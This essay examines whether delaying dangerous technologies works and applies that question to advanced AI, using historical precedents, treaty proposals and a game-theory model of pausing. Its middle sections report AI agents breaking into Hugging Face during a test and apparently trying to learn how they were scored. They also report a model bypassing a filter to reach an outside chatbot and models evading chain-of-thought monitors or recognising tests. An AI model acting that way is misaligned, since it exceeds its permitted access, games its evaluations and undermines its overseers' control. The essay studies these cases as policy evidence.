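Suppose a dangerous technology will be ready in 10 years and a defence against it in 14. A government that relied on delay alone would have to hold the technology back for four years. If extra funding brought the defence forward by three years, a delay of one year would be enough, which would be much easier to enforce. The delay would also have a clear condition for ending, which many past moratoriums lacked.

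Protecting against a technology's harms takes less agreement than banning the technology. A ban can fail if one country or company breaks it, whereas a defence may need only one funder. If ten funders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of supporting a useful vaccine project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

Encryption is a good example of preparing for a technology without delaying it. A powerful quantum computer could break most of the codes in common use, so researchers have designed new ones that should resist it. The US standards agency published its first three standards for these codes in August 2024, before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break the old ones. The protection is incomplete, though, because spies can store today's messages and decode them later.

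Sandberg thinks the strategy works best when a protective technology acts directly on the danger, people can agree on whether it works, and engineers can build on an existing design. Even then, people have to use the technology. The United States introduced electronic locks for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them, installed them slowly and may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

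The biggest difficulty is knowing which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no important military use for it. American engineers then used it in developing stealth bombers. Sandberg rightly replies that some judgements are easier, such as that a new, long-lasting poison is bad, but governments don't need a special strategy to recognise the easy cases.

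### Matching the response to the hazard

The six approaches disagree less when applied to the same kind of hazard. Vlek sorts hazards by how soon the harm comes and how far it spreads, and IRGC adds whether it is irreversible. All six could support delaying a technology whose harm would be quick, global and irreversible. They differ most over slow harms, because trial and error reveals these too late and forecasts of them are unreliable.

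Deciding which kind of hazard a technology poses requires a forecast, and in 1930 hardly anyone would have put CFCs in the right category. The table applies each school's general position to an example, so its entries are inferences, not the schools' own recommendations.

| Hazard | Collingridge | Wildavsky | Sunstein | IRGC | Responsible innovation | Differential development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
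| Reversible, quick, local: a faulty machine | Use it and fix faults | Trial and error | Compare costs and benefits | Ordinary safety rules | Brief consultation | Add safety devices |
| Reversible, quick, global: a faulty software update | Release in stages | Many independent systems | Compare costs and benefits | Backup systems | Consult the users who depend on it | Better recovery tools |
| Irreversible, slow, local: asbestos in a factory | Small scale, long monitoring | Small trials | Compare with substitutes | Exposure limits or substitution | Listen to workers early | Speed up substitutes |
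| Irreversible, slow, global: CFCs | Keep alternatives available | Build resources; prevent harm once predictable | Limits as insurance | Monitoring and a treaty | Public choice of direction and pace | Slow CFCs, speed up substitutes |
| Irreversible, quick, global: a dangerous organism that spreads | Don't release it | Prevent it | Delay, if the cost is bearable | Prohibit or substitute | Pause for public review | Delay until a defence exists |

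## Applying the five claims to advanced AI

Most current proposals to delay AI concern superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing it until the public strongly supports doing so and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

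The Trump administration wants to move quickly on AI because, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*, it thinks slowing down would hand China the lead. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a third position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect rapid progress, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They want institutional reform and a society that copes better with shocks.

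### The record so far

The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024, with special duties for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. This delayed the rules by 12 to 16 months without delaying the technology. It looks like the start of a false negative, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and rules protect few people if companies don't know how to follow them. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images, and the ban took effect within five months.

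Companies' own promises have been easier to undo. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The statement's signatories complain that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The obvious defence is that a company pausing alone would mostly help its rivals. Even if that is true, a promise is weak governance when the company can withdraw it before keeping it becomes expensive.

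The most serious warning came in July 2026, when, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

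TechRadar reports that an OpenAI agent had also hacked an Australian government website in June. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic has disclosed two incidents, and Google and Meta one each. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough. No company had faced a penalty by the autumn, but in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards had been inadequate, according to the Los Angeles Times.

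A lawsuit came four months after a warning, which is quick compared with asbestos, where the first dust rules took 33 years. There is fairly strong evidence that AI governance is weak, but not that this weakness has done great harm, since nobody seems to have been hurt in these break-ins.

People also dispute what went wrong. Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable told TechRadar that calling the agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". Ordinary security rules and liability would solve much of the problem if the main cause was careless engineering. But if it was the agents' behaviour, stronger security will help only until the agents learn to get around it.

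### Which past technologies does AI resemble?

In *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of superintelligence, Nielsen (2026) applies the historical record to AI. Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs all came from people who meant well, and critics got little attention because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to dispute. Nielsen adds the example of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because a form of lithium they thought was inert was not.

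Nielsen worries that superintelligence could uncover such surprises ten or a hundred times faster, while defences often depend on slow institutions. That is a good reason to expect unpleasant discoveries, though a list of failures can't show how often such discoveries happen.

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2024, compared AI more systematically with four earlier technologies.

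| Technology | What AI shares with it | What differs | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Military and civilian uses, high costs of entry, fear of global catastrophe | Commerce leads AI, and its products are digital | Control physical inputs, if the dangerous systems need them |
| The internet | A digital product, developed mostly for civilian use | Early developers saw no overt danger to life | Leave standards to engineers if the risks are small |
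| Encryption | Civilian and military uses, software that people can copy | Governments used it first, and the risks were smaller | Don't rely on controlling software |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers raise the alarm, private developers lead | Laboratories handle physical samples, and researchers agreed there were real risks | Build agreement before attempting a moratorium |

None of the four precedents fits AI as a whole. Vermeer thinks the right model depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be, how much it costs to build and whether it needs equipment that governments can monitor. Genetic engineering is the most relevant precedent for delay, but Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. When an open letter proposed a six-month pause in 2023, even many of its signatories ignored it.

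Vermeer acknowledged that an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk could change this. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed officials, but it did far less than Hiroshima to raise public awareness of such risk.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Common caveats in them are that AI has uses across the whole economy, software is harder to inspect than uranium, private companies lead the work, and governments don't agree on the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because we can also learn from the policies that don't carry over. Many of the works reject copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, but keep the idea of controlling a scarce input. For AI that input would be advanced chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Controlling chips has limits, though, because they give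 off no radiation to detect, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can run it without repeating the training.

Bostrom advises developing superintelligence quickly and pausing just before releasing it, but the leading team might have very little time to pause. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader even under wartime secrecy.

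AI also differs from asbestos in the features that most affect whether the lessons of asbestos apply to it. The agents' break-ins came to light within weeks or months, not decades, and small accidents have come first, as in aviation. But nobody can recall model weights once a company has published them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the hardest problems in making AI safe may appear only when systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

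The dispute over whether the second claim applies to advanced AI is about whether today's incidents are small versions of the feared catastrophe. If they are, regulators can learn from them as air-crash investigators learn from crashes. But if a superintelligent system would behave well until it could no longer be stopped, a run of minor incidents followed by improvements could be falsely reassuring. The historical record doesn't settle this, so the second claim has weak support for superintelligence and better support for current AI.

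### What OpenAI's pauses changed

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the most direct evidence on whether governance improves during a delay. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on the latest models it intended to release. In August it said publicly that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

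Engineers used the time to isolate untrusted code, tighten network restrictions and remove vulnerable shared services. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. If a likely breach of a critical boundary triggered an alert, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or OpenAI expected them to stop the work. The largest planned training run stayed on hold.

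The new system failed an early test. On 20 September OpenAI asked a model to find obscure information without internet access. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, when the model's searches failed, it tried to reach a public chatbot, and a filter blocked it. It then found another route, tested the connection with a simple question about France and sent 18 more requests for help with its task. The monitor raised an alert, but the automatic stop didn't work, and staff took two and a half hours to shut the test down, five times the limit set in August.

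OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had itself attacked the system again. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. InfoCom's Greek report *OpenAI Will Train Its Advanced Models Without Internet Access* (2026) explains that the models now search a large stored copy of web pages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for a company acting alone, since research teams might have to move into the data centres. Using a stored copy seems to have avoided the worst of that burden.

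OpenAI also built a central switch called Control Room. Before a model produces output, the software running it must get permission from Control Room, and a refusal takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop. The Insider's *OpenAI Introduces Control Room, Which Stops an AI Model in 35 Seconds*, a Russian report, adds that every agent job now needs an approved safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe. Safety cases resemble a principle of nuclear regulation that Hatz describes, under which the operator must show that a risk is below a set level.

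These are real improvements for pauses of about two weeks each. The September pause had a specific purpose and a condition for ending, like the successful pause on recombinant DNA. But the break-ins, not the passage of time, prompted the work, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes possible review by a committee of its foundation's board, which is not an outside regulator.

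### Monitoring gets harder as models improve

While OpenAI was improving its containment, monitoring became harder. Monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

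OpenAI's own research points to the same conclusion. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning reveals. Better basic training improves the first ability, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

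GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November after both pauses, fits this pattern. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety document, which reports that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Its scores on most alignment tests were similar, but Mowshowitz interprets this as a decline in alignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

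Monitorability declines as models become more capable, so stopping the training of new models would stop the decline. This is a reason for a longer delay, but the delay wouldn't reverse the decline. Researchers would still have to find a method that works on stronger models, and they might need some access to those models to test it.

Public institutions have changed less than OpenAI has. AISI's access to new models depends on voluntary agreements, and in September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that testing later resumed. On 30 November AISI's leaders warned the prime minister that AI could greatly speed up AI research in 2027. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they plan to propose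 voluntary standards and acknowledge that outsiders often can't check whether a company meets its own standards.

The evidence for the third claim is therefore good for narrow engineering problems and poor for public oversight. Supporters of a long delay could reply that nobody has tried one. But the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major change in global institutions usually takes a crisis. The United Nations found in 2024 that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

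### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed plan for enforcing a delay. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Their treaty, which could last for decades, would begin with the United States and China and spread to other countries through incentives, export controls and, if necessary, sanctions.

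The treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Inspectors would track chips from the factory and monitor how data centres use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for breaking the upper limit.

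A chip limit alone would gradually fail, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. If such advances cut the computing needed to a third each year, a legal training run three years from now would match one 27 times as large today. The treaty therefore also forbids some research on algorithms. This ban is its weakest part, because inspectors can count chips but would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to find a few people working on an algorithm, much as von Neumann feared.

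AI meets only some of the conditions that favour lasting restraint. Its facilities are fairly visible and few companies supply its chips, but developers stand to make enormous profits along the way, and people in the field disagree about the danger. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed treaty doesn't exist. They also estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

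That estimate is a problem for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. Congress has not passed it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill reaches too far. Early bills against human cloning also reached too far. An American law could make a treaty easier by showing China that the United States was willing to stop, but by itself it would bind only one of the two countries that matter most.

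British leaders have asked for something milder. In September, former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence that would not ban innovation, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Prime minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Neither proposal would necessarily delay advanced AI.

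### When would a country choose to pause?

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that whether countries would gain by racing to build superintelligence depends on how bad losing control of it would be. The usual objection to a treaty is that each country would gain by racing whatever the other did. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, which reduces each country's payoff by *C*.

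Take two equally capable countries, with *W* at 1, so that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent (when *σ*, which measures technological uncertainty, is 0.1). Racing is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*),

which is less than 0.5 if *C* is more than about 1.6. Above that level, a country that expects its rival to pause will want to pause too. If it expects its rival to race, it will pause only if *C* is more than about 8.9. Between the two figures both countries prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other.

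The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for equally capable countries:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| As above | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Losing is less costly (*W* = 0.7) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| More technological uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5 per cent risk, not 15 | *C* above 2.9 | *C* above 5.2 |

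A joint pause is harder to reach when one country is ahead. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning, it will join a pause when *C* is above 0.4, but the country behind will join only when *C* is above 2.8.

The model refutes the idea that racing is always the rational choice, since a country would surely lose more than nine times as much from human extinction as it could gain by winning. It doesn't show that governments see things this way. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded after a British summit in 2023. Chesterman notes that by 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes and that the next big summit had replaced "safety" with "action". Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

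The model also leaves out undetected cheating, which the Biological Weapons Convention failed to prevent. One proposal in Hatz avoids relying on trust by having each power threaten to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence. That might deter a power from rushing to build it, but governments would have to judge from outside how close their rivals were, and a mistake could start a war.

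The fourth claim is the weakest of the five for now. The sides mainly disagree about whether inspectors could reliably verify how others use their chips and whether China would agree to stop. Hatz cites one researcher, Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification could become manageable if governments developed the methods in advance. Governments could do that work without anyone pausing.

### What a delay would forgo

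Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful capabilities, end the American lead in AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. But people could keep using existing AI, so they would lose only what better models would have added.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths delaying advanced AI would cause, but we can calculate how much the delay would have to reduce the risk of everyone dying to offset them. If better AI would prevent 1 per cent of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a 20-year delay would result in about 12 million more deaths. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.15 percentage points.

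| Share of deaths that better AI would prevent | Lives lost in a 20-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 12 million | 0.15 percentage points |
| 10 per cent | 124 million | 1.5 percentage points |
| 50 per cent | 620 million | 7.5 percentage points |

These figures make delay look worse by assuming that the benefits would otherwise begin at once and by counting the death of a 90-year-old the same as the death of a child. They also leave out future generations, which makes delay look worse, and lost income, which makes it look better.

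Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. If a 20-year delay reduced that risk by even a fifth, it would be worthwhile in the first two rows. But the 10 per cent figure comes from surveys and personal judgements, not from any record of similar events. How much a delay would reduce the risk also depends on whether the delay holds and whether people use the time to make AI safer.

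People who want speed also cite the danger of falling behind. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argued that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion. This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a verified agreement that would stop both countries.

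### Reform without delay

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think that organisations take a long time to adapt to new technology, and that AI is improving much faster on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones. If they are right, much of the benefit over the next few years could come from learning to use existing models, so halting new ones would sacrifice less benefit than advocates of speed fear. Many harms would also arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond, which means a halt would prevent less harm than advocates of a ban hope.

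They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Nielsen gives the good example of fire. People dealt with it by changing building materials, writing fire codes and paying for alarms and fire brigades, rather than by making safe matches. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. AI can help with this sort of defence too. TechRadar reports that two British government pilots using AI have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in official systems.

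*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy. It recommends that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and that governments collect reports of harm after release. Governments could adopt all of these measures while development continues, and incident reports would supply the kind of evidence that asbestos regulators lacked.

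Slow adoption protects people only from harms that occur after AI is adopted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had decided how to use them. Safety rules reduce that kind of risk only if they also cover developers' internal testing.
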